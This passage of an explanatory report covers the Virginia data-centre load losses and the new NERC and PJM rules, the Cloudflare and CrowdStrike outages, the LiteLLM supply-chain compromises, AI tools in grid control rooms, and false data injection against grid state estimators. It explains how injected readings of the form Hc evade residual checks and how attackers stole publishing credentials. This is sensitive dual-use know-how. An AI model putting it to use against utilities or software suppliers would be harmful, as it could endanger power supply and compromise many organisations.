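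High voltage caused a similar cycle in Spain, but in Virginia several things stopped it. Some capacitors disconnected automatically, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. Two shunt reactors came into service at 7:59. Generators also responded automatically to the rising voltage by absorbing reactive power. Wharton gives readings of 266 megavars for one generator near the data centres and 150 for another further away. Many of the Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust to voltage in this way.

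### Why owners choose sensitive settings

NERC asked data-centre owners why their load had disconnected from the grid. The owners explained that they design their protection to keep equipment running through voltage disturbances. By that standard, the backup systems had worked as intended. Computers and cooling equipment are both sensitive to poor voltage, and a data centre can't run for long without cooling.

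Counting dips also makes sense for the data centre's owner. Repeated dips can be a sign that the supply is about to fail altogether, and each one makes the site rely on batteries meant for short periods. The owner probably loses little by switching to diesel power early if the grid turns out to be fine, but could lose customers' work by switching too late.

Data centre owners face the same incentive problem as a utility connecting its equipment. Each owner benefits from a cautious setting, while everyone on the grid shares the risk of thousands of megawatts of demand disconnecting at once. A single owner who chose a less sensitive setting would take on more risk and barely reduce the total demand that disconnects.

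Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, called the data centres "too sensitive" and said they should stay connected when the grid clears a fault normally. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics disconnected during minor disturbances, and adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

The owners' needs and the grid's may be easier to reconcile than this disagreement suggests. A data centre can protect its servers with batteries during a dip of 66 milliseconds without staying off the grid for hours. Owens reports that Ireland's grid operators have proposed a rule that would let a site switch to backup during a dip, but would generally require it to restore at least 90% of its previous demand within 500 milliseconds of the fault clearing and the voltage recovering.

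A battery UPS that normally switches back quickly might only need different settings to comply, but a rotary system that staff have to switch back would need more work. There is some evidence that settings can help from Texas, where the Gulf Coast industrial site was better able to ride through faults after changes to its motor drive settings and internal controls.

Rules for reconnecting matter because the grid could still be at risk after a fault clears. ESIG warns that if the load stays disconnected, lines could overload, generators could disconnect and, in the worst case, the voltage could collapse. But if the load returned suddenly, generators would have to increase their output just as quickly, which would also be difficult. NERC therefore recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on how fast those customers may reconnect.

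### How much of the load is AI?

The 3,800 megawatts of load that left the grid in Virginia came from data centres, but it would be wrong to call it "AI load". Neither NERC nor PJM says how much of it was used for AI, and the same buildings also host websites, business software and stored files. Dominion says the two clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, a claim that is hard to check.

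This kind of event did not begin with data centres. Owens cites a West Texas disturbance on 7 December 2022, in which demand fell by about 1,560 megawatts. Oil and gas facilities accounted for around 420 megawatts of that and ten large electronic loads for about 162. Ireland had four notable losses of data-centre demand, growing from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 megawatts in May 2025.

AI adds to this risk mainly by increasing data-centre load. Industry data that NERC used to plan its rules showed 41,827 megawatts of active US data-centre load, with another 37,675 expected by the end of 2027. If most of the new sites are clustered and use the same settings as the old ones, one fault could remove much more demand from the grid than in 2026.

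AI training can also disturb a grid without a fault on a line. ESIG describes how large, sudden changes in a training cluster's power use can set off oscillations that damage equipment or disconnect other users. Such changes did not cause the losses in Virginia.

Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 incident involved an attack. NERC and Dominion traced the faults to a failed arrestor in 2024 and a badly fitted connection in 2026, and the data centres' own protection systems then disconnected them from the grid. Assessing what a deliberate attack on the grid could achieve needs separate evidence.

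### What the new rules require

NERC's mandatory standards apply only to organisations it has registered, and its registration criteria did not cover data centres. So NERC began by putting pressure on the companies that supply them.

In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert recommending better practices. It cited several unexpected losses of more than 1,000 megawatts, most of them in 2024 or 2025. Replies to the alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, NERC's term for the electricity demand of computing facilities such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines.

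NERC's *Essential Action to Industry*, issued on 4 May 2026, raised the alert to Level 3. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* describes this as the highest level and one that NERC rarely uses. Under the alert's seven "essential actions", grid companies should, among other things, collect data centres' UPS settings, study what would happen if many sites left the grid together, install fault recorders and set up direct communication with the sites.

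Recipients had to report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the actions. The alert is also weak on the problem seen in Virginia. Its instruction to grid companies to prevent normal faults from cutting off data centres excludes cases where the customers' own controls reduce the load. It calls for grid companies to work with customers on ride-through at the sites themselves "where possible".

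The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, made the work on standards compulsory on 16 July, six days before the largest loss. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gives NERC until 31 December 2026 to submit its initial standards. NERC had already planned to file by then, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. The order also requires a plan for the next set of standards by 1 March 2027.

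*NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) summarises the three drafts. CLO-001 covers grid connections, studies and computer models. CLO-002 covers operating data and communication, and CLO-003 covers coordinating protection equipment and recording disturbances.

In April, NERC proposed registering sites of at least 20 megawatts connected at 60 kilovolts or more. By August it had raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. According to Brinckman, the higher thresholds cover 86% of the data-centre load expected by the end of 2027. The sites left out account for about 11,000 megawatts, but they are spread across the country and could not all respond to one local fault.

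The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements as Large-Load Transfers Raise Stability*).

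NERC's first standards omit the most direct remedy, a minimum requirement for data centres to ride through voltage and frequency disturbances. A data centre could apparently provide accurate models, answer the grid operator's calls and record every fault, and still disconnect at the third voltage dip. These measures should at least make the next sudden loss of load easier to predict.

NERC expects to include ride-through in a standard in 2027. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that a draft NERC white paper recommends recently adopted Texas rules as a baseline. The Texas rules also limit how quickly large loads can increase their demand when they return to the grid. Other regions could adapt the rules to their own grids.

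PJM (2026) proposed its own ride-through requirements on 16 November instead of waiting for a national rule. They would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more, which already account for around 10,000 megawatts of demand in its region. PJM says compliance would have reduced the effects of the July event, which is reasonable if that event was mainly a ride-through failure. It also says the recent losses "posed serious threats" to the grid, a stronger description than its August statement that the July loss had no significant effect on reliability. Both could be true, since a loss that the grid survived comfortably might still be a warning about a larger one.

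If FERC agrees, the rules will take effect on 16 January 2027. New sites will have to show that they comply before connecting. Existing sites will have a year to comply, so data centres like those that left the grid in July could keep their current settings until January 2028.

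## Faults and attacks that spread through one software supplier

The voltage dips in Virginia reached only the data centres near the faulty line, which disconnected together because they had similar settings. A software supplier, by contrast, can send the same file to computers on every continent within minutes, and a bad file can cause a common-mode failure among all of them. This happened by accident to customers of CrowdStrike in July 2024 and of Cloudflare in November 2025. In March 2026, thieves exploited the same kind of channel by publishing altered versions of LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI models.

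### The file that stopped Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that receives requests to its customers' websites, filters out attacks and passes on the rest. One of its filters, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to have come from an automated program. Website owners can write rules that block requests with suspicious scores.

The model's input includes a file of "features", the traits it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare generates a new feature file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

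According to Cloudflare's (2025) incident report, published on the day of the outage, 18 November, a database query compiles this list. The query didn't specify a database, which had never mattered because it returned results from only one. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions as part of a security improvement, which gave the query access to a second database containing the underlying tables. The query then began to return duplicate entries.

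The software that carries customers' traffic reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. Cloudflare was using about 60. The duplicates took the file past 200, and the software crashed. In its report, Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would only take 60 features to 120, and doesn't explain the difference.

The outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including the social network X (CyberInsider, 2025). Visitors to affected sites saw an error page. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, found that the servers were returning errors and that network connections were not the problem.

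### Two hours of looking in the wrong place

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 (Cloudflare gives both) | Errors begin |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two internal services fall back to an older version of the traffic software, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, concentrate on restoring an earlier one |
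| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new feature files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Engineers first investigated Workers KV, a storage service that was responding badly because it depended on the crashed software. They also suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. Cloudflare had seen several large DDoS attacks in the weeks before.

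The errors came and went, which made an attack seem plausible. Cloudflare was applying the permission change gradually across its database servers, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a server that already had the change. Every five minutes, the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's public status page also went down, although it runs entirely on other companies' equipment. This was a coincidence, but some engineers took it as a sign that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page.

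Changing a few servers at a time normally keeps any problem small. Here the database was changed gradually, but the file it produced still went everywhere at once, so the gradual change did not contain the fault. It also made the fault harder to recognise.

The crash also disabled some of the tools that customers might have used to respond. Most could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page uses Turnstile, the company's test for whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had stopped loading. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of an hour.

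### The model was not at fault

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles requests on a website's behalf, and the two versions failed differently. The new version returned errors for requests that depended on Bot Management. The old version kept traffic flowing but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real people. Customers on the old version who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

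On the old version, every request got a score of zero, whatever it looked like, though to someone who was blocked it would have looked as if an AI had mistaken them for a robot. The fault lay in the software that supplied the model with its input, so a more accurate model would have failed in the same way. A model that misclassified the same kinds of request for every customer would be a different problem, with different remedies.

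AI contributed indirectly to the outage. Cloudflare's bot-detection model needs fresh input to recognise new bots, so the company had a channel that could send changes to its whole network every few minutes.

Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks data from users, and to add more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network. It also said it would review how each part of the proxy handles errors and stop error reports from overloading its servers, since its debugging systems had slowed responses during the outage by using too much processing power. These repairs should prevent a bad input file from stopping traffic. Cloudflare's initial list of repairs doesn't include sending the file to a few servers before the rest.

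### CrowdStrike and the missing value

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but businesses that run critical services rely on Falcon. TechTarget reported that the outage grounded airlines and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

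CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the Falcon program on each computer and the files it frequently receives, which contain patterns to look for. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The company's tests missed this because they always had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. Several real updates used the same wildcard and caused no trouble, which may have made the new type look safer than it was.

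One of the patterns sent on 19 July had a specific requirement in the 21st field, so the program tried to read a 21st value, which didn't exist. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's validation software had approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Each new version of the program goes through Windows certification, but CrowdStrike treats the pattern files as data and can change them between certifications.

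Falcon also contains AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty file belonged to a separate system of behavioural rules. Both outages began when a company sent out a data file that its own software couldn't handle, rather than with a bad decision by an AI. Cloudflare's software crashed when the file exceeded a built-in limit, while CrowdStrike's lacked the check that would have caught the missing value.

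Cloudflare also recovered much more easily. It sent a good file through the channel that had carried the bad one, and most traffic was flowing again within six minutes. CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers' computers, and because Falcon loads early in startup, a computer could crash again before it downloaded a correction. Staff had to fix each machine by hand unless they found a way to automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of online Windows computers running Falcon was back to more than 97% of its earlier level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

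### What staged release would have changed

Security companies update every customer at once so that when they see a new attack on one, they can protect the others before the attacker reaches them. Cloudflare says it is critical to send out its feature file often and rapidly because attackers change their tactics quickly. CrowdStrike designed its pattern files so that it could respond to new threats without changing the program.

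In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines, watches for problems and then extends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike concluded that it should release every new set of patterns this way, and changed its system to do so. Staging would probably have worked well in July 2024, because a computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows produced the kind of event that the pattern examined. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

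The cost is that everyone outside the first group waits for protection. Let q be the chance that an update is faulty and D the damage if it crashes a machine. Let r be the chance per hour that a machine without the update suffers an attack that the update would have stopped, A the damage from that attack, and h the delay in hours. For a machine outside the first group, waiting is worthwhile if

q × D > r × h × A

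Suppose one update in 10,000 is faulty, an attack does ten times as much damage as a crash, and the delay is four hours. Waiting is then better if fewer than one machine in 400,000 would suffer the attack each hour. These numbers are invented, and the hourly attack rate is hard to know in advance. It would be tiny for most updates and much higher during an attack that was already spreading, so a supplier could sensibly use long delays for routine updates and short ones for emergencies.

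The formula also treats each machine separately, which probably makes staging look less valuable than it is. A hospital can work around the loss of one computer but may have to cancel operations if it loses them all at once. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the first group always reveals the fault. A fault that took a week to appear would get through a four-hour trial.

Staff also have the least time to check their work during emergencies. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare had another that lasted about 25 minutes. It came after engineers changed the company's configuration to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites.

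Staging would be harder for Cloudflare's feature file, because a new version appears every five minutes and a trial of several hours would leave most of the network with an old one. But a one-minute trial on a few servers would probably have exposed the November fault, because the software crashed when it read the file. Cloudflare also ended the outage by restoring an earlier file, which suggests that the model can work for a while without the newest one.

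### The malicious releases of LiteLLM

Many companies use AI models from several providers, and LiteLLM lets their programs connect to all of them through a single interface. Developers install it from PyPI, the public index of Python software, between 15 and 20 million times a week. LiteLLM needs the access keys for each AI service it connects to, and it often runs on systems that store other passwords. According to researchers at the security company Sonatype, cited in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), attackers who compromise LiteLLM can therefore collect valuable secrets without breaking into the AI providers themselves.

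On 24 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two versions of the LiteLLM library containing code that steals credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the code searched for secrets including server and cloud account keys, database passwords and others stored in a computer's settings. In the first version, the malicious code ran only if a program used a particular part of LiteLLM, but in the second, installing the library was enough to run it.

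Datadog Security Labs stresses that these were releases of the real project, not a fake with a similar name. A developer who checked the name before installing would still have received the malware.

The attackers probably reached LiteLLM through another supplier. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame Trivy, a security scanner that TeamPCP had compromised five days earlier. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the newest version of Trivy to check LiteLLM's code for weaknesses, and the same environment held the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised copy of Trivy read those passwords.

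Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* treats this route as a working hypothesis. The company's researchers examined build records from the days before the attack and found a clean version of Trivy in every run they sampled. They think a developer or another automated job may have downloaded the bad version elsewhere. The scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, so a compromised scanner could have taken far more than the publishing passwords.

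Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its passwords over several days after an earlier breach. According to Help Net Security, the company thinks the attacker may have used a password that still worked to steal the new ones.

### How long the malware was available

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
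| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The middle row comes from *LiteLLM Hack* by FutureSearch, the research company that first reported the malware to PyPI. The longest estimate, from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), is the most credible because PyPI controls the downloads. The shorter estimates would also mean that the malware was gone before PyPI received its first report, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Boost Security records that the package had still not been withdrawn at 12:49 UTC, more than two hours after the first upload at 10:39. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library before 16:00 to check their systems.

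Callum McMahon of FutureSearch found the malware because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself, which badly disrupted his computer. Without that bug, the theft might have continued unnoticed for much longer.

The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. They used the account of LiteLLM's chief executive to close the public discussion in which a researcher had reported the malware. They then filled the discussion with automated comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" Boost Security counted 334 comments, of which 293 were automated.

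### Who the attack reached

The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many victims an attack has. Automated systems often install the same library many times a day, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. But a single installation on a machine with access to a company's passwords could expose all of them.

Developers who requested the newest version of LiteLLM during those hours got the malware, but those who specified an older version were safe. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM says its own cloud service and the official ready-made package for running it as a server were unaffected.

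Many people had LiteLLM only because another program installed it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have allowed the malicious versions. It did not count packages that depend on those packages, so the true reach was wider.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had affected about 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build systems. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK warned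 that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and still need independent verification. Intruders probably used stolen passwords at fewer organisations than were exposed.

### The same channel for accidents and attacks

In each of these cases, computers automatically accepted a file because it came from a trusted supplier. That trust allowed mistakes at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare to spread, and allowed TeamPCP to spread malware without breaking into each victim separately. An attacker still needs control of the channel that delivers these files, or a weakness that allows more than a crash. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that nobody could have used the July 2024 bug to take over a computer.

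Attacks are harder to notice than crashes, and withdrawing the malicious file doesn't end them. Cloudflare's customers recovered once the working file arrived, but a password stolen through LiteLLM could be used until its owner changed it.

Staged release by the supplier also helps much less against an attack, since an attacker who controls the release process can skip the stages. Customers can protect themselves by waiting before they install new releases. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Both malicious versions of LiteLLM were gone within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have avoided them.

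Like staged release, cooldowns delay urgent repairs along with everything else, so PyPI advises developers to pair them with tools that find security updates and install them immediately. Cooldowns also depend on someone else finding the malware first. If everyone waited three days, researchers who scan new releases would have to find it, and an accident like McMahon's would be less likely to expose an attack early.

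### The second attack on LiteLLM

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system and began signing releases so that users could verify where each one came from. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones tied to a project's official release system. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack, because the intruders would have had to take over the release system itself.

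On 21 October 2026, attackers took over LiteLLM's release system. They used three engineers' accounts to change the release process, approve a malicious version and delete records of their actions. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system built, signed and published the malware. Because a signature can only confirm that a release came from the supplier's system, a valid one does not show that the supplier meant to publish it.

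The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes. This time the official server packages were also infected, and stayed available for more than two and a half hours. About four and a half hours after the theft, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon cloud passwords and checking whether they gave access to AI models.

An AI tool may have helped the attackers get in. LiteLLM believes they took the engineers' login tokens from the logs of one of its internal systems. The company had seen cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, included a user's token in its output, where LiteLLM's software could record it.

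A three-day cooldown would also have protected developers from the October release on PyPI. But LiteLLM initially suspected that the attackers had entered its internal system through a recently patched vulnerability, which would mean the system got the patch too late or not at all. The company has since said some of its early assumptions were wrong, but did not specify in its summary whether this was one of them.

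## AI tools in grid control rooms

Grid operators also depend on outside suppliers, and some of the software they buy or test now includes AI. The harm a faulty tool could cause depends largely on how much control it has over the grid. Some tools only help engineers study a future grid offline, so staff may have months to notice a mistake. Others advise an operator who has to decide within minutes. A tool with closed-loop control would adjust equipment before anyone had checked its output.

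The AI tools that grid operators have described publicly nearly all do studies or give advice, and several are still trials.

### What the tools do

Forecasting is the most established use. Operators decide a day ahead which power plants should be ready, so they need to predict demand as well as wind and solar output. ERCOT associates machine learning with more accurate and reliable forecasts. NLR also lists price forecasting and outage prediction as uses.

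A demand forecast affects how the grid runs the next day, even though it can't open a breaker. If it is 2 gigawatts too low, the operator may have too few plants ready and discover the shortage only as demand climbs.

PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Virginia, uses AI in offline planning. Developers must apply to connect a power plant to its grid, and some applications run to 6,000 pages. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that a tool called HyperQ can check an application for errors in minutes, which normally takes weeks. *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (PJM, 2026) reports that 715 of the 811 proposals submitted in the first round under PJM's new rules qualified for study, with a total capacity of 201.5 gigawatts. PJM will evaluate HyperQ's impact throughout this round, which it expects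 to complete in 2028. A mistake by HyperQ is unlikely to endanger the grid directly, because each project must still go through a study lasting one or two years.

The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, is trying AI closer to the control desk. Its staff process many requests to take lines and power plants out of service for maintenance. If a request gives the wrong date, engineers may study the grid as if a line will be in service when it won't be. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot of Genie, a tool made by the software company OATI. Genie searches past requests and operating procedures, flags anything unusual in a new request and suggests what to do next. An operator could ask which requests might limit Path 66, a group of lines between California and Oregon, the following day. The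 answer would cite the requests and procedures it was based on, and the operator would still make the decision.

Users were due to start testing Genie by the end of 2025. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a panel at a 2026 engineering conference, says the speakers, including some from the California operator, had "real deployment experience". But OATI sells Genie, so independent results would be more persuasive.

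US national laboratories are developing more ambitious assistants. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system in which language models interpret an operator's question, established grid software does the calculations, and the language models then explain the results. One part takes weather forecasts, simulates a hurricane and looks for equipment that could fail. NLR's eGridGPT connects a language model to a "digital twin", a simulation of the grid that takes in real measurements. NLR has also built SEA-IT, a tool that sorts alarms.

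Brookhaven National Laboratory leads work on GridFM, a model for planning studies. The US Department of Energy is funding three years of research that aims to simulate 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours (*Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*).

| Tool | Use | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning forecasts | Predict demand, renewable output and prices | Advice that feeds into the next day's schedule | On the market and in use |
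| HyperQ | Checks applications from new power plants | Offline study | In use while PJM evaluates it |
| Genie | Checks maintenance requests | Advice | Pilot |
| GridMind | Runs grid studies and explains the results | Advice | Laboratory tests on standard grid models |
| eGridGPT and SEA-IT | Simulate scenarios and sort alarms | Advice | Research |
| GridFM | Simulates the effects of new loads | Offline study | Research |

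### Does AI control a grid today?

None of the tools in the table controls equipment by itself. *Market Insight*, by the analyst firm Verdantix, finds that utilities are adopting AI faster in forecasting and planning, but that its use for autonomous real-time control remains limited. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the programme for a February 2026 conference session on Genie, describes the AI applications available until then as mostly customer chatbots, forecasting and other cautious uses. OATI sponsored the session and had a reason to make earlier products sound modest, but the programme's description is consistent with Verdantix's finding.

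India is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 its power minister said the government was exploring AI for the grid, according to the Hindustan Times article *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance*. The renewable energy minister added that human oversight had to remain central.

AI does not run the power grid. Protective relays and the software that adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold the frequency steady act without human approval, but they follow fixed rules, so engineers can usually predict what they will do.

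At the edges of the grid, though, some AI probably acts without human approval. A person has no time to approve the actions of a battery that must respond within one second, so any AI that operates it must be in closed-loop control. One badly run battery would hardly affect a large grid, but thousands running the same software could.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* also describes an analysis of how vendors are adding AI to SCADA and to the software utilities use to manage energy and outages. A utility may therefore acquire an AI feature when it upgrades a product it already owns, without a pilot or an announcement, and a list of announced projects would miss it.

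Software that gives advice can also come close to controlling the grid. In NLR's illustration of its alarm tool, the software alerts an operator that the frequency is falling and offers to change the output of power plants, and the operator answers yes or no. This can help an operator who understands the situation, but one who accepts every suggestion is approving actions without checking them. NLR lists a fully automated combination of eGridGPT and the digital twin as a next step, and wants more automation, especially for emergencies.

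### Why operators want the help

Control-room staff already make mistakes, and the strongest argument for these tools is that staff have too much to check. One of the problems NLR wants eGridGPT to solve is the number of alarms, which it puts at 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody can read each alarm properly at that rate, so operators have to guess which ones matter and may guess wrong.

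Maintenance requests arrive more slowly, but Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan say that staff have to verify every one because a single error can be costly. They describe the work as repetitive and time-consuming. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains that engineers read the requests for mentions of things like transformers and downed lines, then calculate how each could affect the grid. People tend to lose concentration on this sort of task, but software checks every request equally thoroughly. OATI adds that many of today's operators are less experienced than their predecessors were.

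Speed matters because a grid can fail in so many ways. Engineers often want to know what would happen if two lines failed together. The Polish grid model that Korkali and colleagues used has 2,886 links, which makes about 4.2 million pairs. One use NLR gives for eGridGPT is studying 1,000 scenarios every 30 minutes. At that rate, studying every pair would take 87 days, compared with six minutes at GridFM's target rate. The two systems simulate different things, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why engineers now study only a small selection of cases. Hendrik Hamann, who leads the GridFM project, makes this argument in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*.

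Some claims about speed are targets, such as the US Department of Energy's hope that AI will help people make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster. An Argonne official said at a conference in November 2026 that a new model had done computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. That figure comes from demonstration projects, and faster computation doesn't speed up the rest of a study. If a study takes ten days and five of them are spent gathering data and discussing the results, faster computation can't cut it to less than five days.

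There is less evidence that the tools reduce errors. Argonne reports that GridMind consistently produced correct results, but gives no error rate. The California operator could test this by planting known mistakes in old maintenance requests and comparing how many its engineers find with and without Genie. OATI has made such testing easier by dividing Genie into small agents, each with one task. Latitude Media reports that OATI is testing the agents separately and will then run them in parallel before gradually adding them to the operator's system.

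However good the software is, an AI assistant that only gives advice can't help when a grid fails faster than operators can read. An assistant might have helped in the half hour before the Iberian blackout, for example by warning that the grid was running short of ways to lower its voltage, but nobody would have had time to read its recommendations in the final 24 seconds.

### False readings that agree with each other

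Any tool that analyses the current state of the grid depends on measurements, which are never perfect. A program called a state estimator takes readings from many meters and calculates the grid state that best fits them, including the voltage at each point. Other software then uses this estimate to work out what would happen if a line failed. If an AI assistant ran such studies, any error in the estimate would carry over into its results.

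Because meters sometimes fail, the estimator checks whether their readings are consistent. For example, the power flowing into a junction has to equal the power flowing out. If meters show 100 megawatts arriving on one line and 60 and 40 leaving on two others, the readings agree. If the first meter wrongly shows 120, the readings conflict and the software can raise an alarm.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some false readings will always pass this check. They used a simplified model in which the readings depend on the state of the grid in a linear way:

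z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the true state and e is ordinary meter error. H is a matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The estimator finds x̂, the state that fits the readings best, and then calculates how far the real readings are from the ones that x̂ would produce. This gap is the residual:

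r = z − Hx̂

If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the software reports bad data.

Now suppose that an attacker adds an error of the form Hc to the readings, where c can be any shift in the estimated state. The readings would change in exactly this way if the state of the grid really had shifted by c, so the best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

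The estimate is now wrong by c, but the residual is unchanged, so if the true readings passed the check, the false ones will too. At the junction, for example, the false readings could show 120 megawatts arriving and 72 and 48 leaving. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it would reject the true readings just as readily as the false ones.

The attack is difficult in practice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would have to know the grid's layout, which is hard to find out, and alter readings before they reached the estimator. Breaking into the equipment that supplies those readings is a separate problem. The proof also applies only to the linear model. In a more realistic nonlinear model, the false readings needed for a given shift would depend on the current state of the grid, so the attacker would also have to know that state.

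This attack doesn't require AI, but AI could make it easier to learn a grid's layout. Thapa and colleagues warn about "shadow AI", in which employees use chatbots without their organisation's approval and may send operational information to another company's servers. They also point out that language models can sometimes reveal their training data, which could include descriptions of a grid.

AI might help defenders too. A model given the weather and the time of day could flag an implausible estimate of a town's demand even when the meters agreed with each other, though it would probably miss a small shift. Protecting the meters is more dependable, because an attacker who can't change a protected reading has to choose an error in the estimate that doesn't require changing it. If the protected meters are enough to determine the state of the grid by themselves, no error meets this condition.

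### Conditions the model has not met

A model can also make errors when every measurement is accurate, because it learns from past conditions and the grid sometimes enters new ones. In February 2021, a severe cold spell hit Texas. According to NLR, peak demand there was 57 gigawatts in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one, but actual demand reached 69. A forecasting model trained on ordinary Texas winters would have had few similar examples to learn from.

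The usual measures of accuracy can hide this weakness. If a model's forecast is wrong by 1% on 364 days of the year and by 15% on the coldest day, its average error for the year is 1.04%, which looks excellent. But 15% of 69 gigawatts is more than 10 gigawatts, or the output of about ten large nuclear reactors, on the day when the grid has the least spare capacity. Buyers should therefore ask how a model did on the worst days as well as on average.

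Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, lists extreme cases missing from a model's training data among the hurdles to using AI in grid operation. He also lists a lack of training data, because confidentiality agreements cover much of the information a model would need. These agreements make extreme cases even rarer in the training data, since a developer may not be allowed to use data from another utility's emergencies.

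Recent experiments show more about how AI performs on familiar grids than on unfamiliar ones. Argonne tested GridMind on several standard grid models, using language models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and assessed its accuracy, speed and reliability. Argonne reports correct results and clear reasoning across the language models. However, these grid models are common in research, and a system that does well on them could still struggle with a damaged grid whose sensors are giving incomplete data.

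Brookhaven's researchers looked more directly at unfamiliar grids with GENCO, a neural network that estimates how power flows through a grid. Engineers normally calculate this with slower software based on the equations of physics. The team trained GENCO on 100 pieces of other grids before adapting it to a new one, so it needed about half as many examples from the new grid. But the researchers say that good performance on a completely new layout, with no examples from it, "remains an open challenge".

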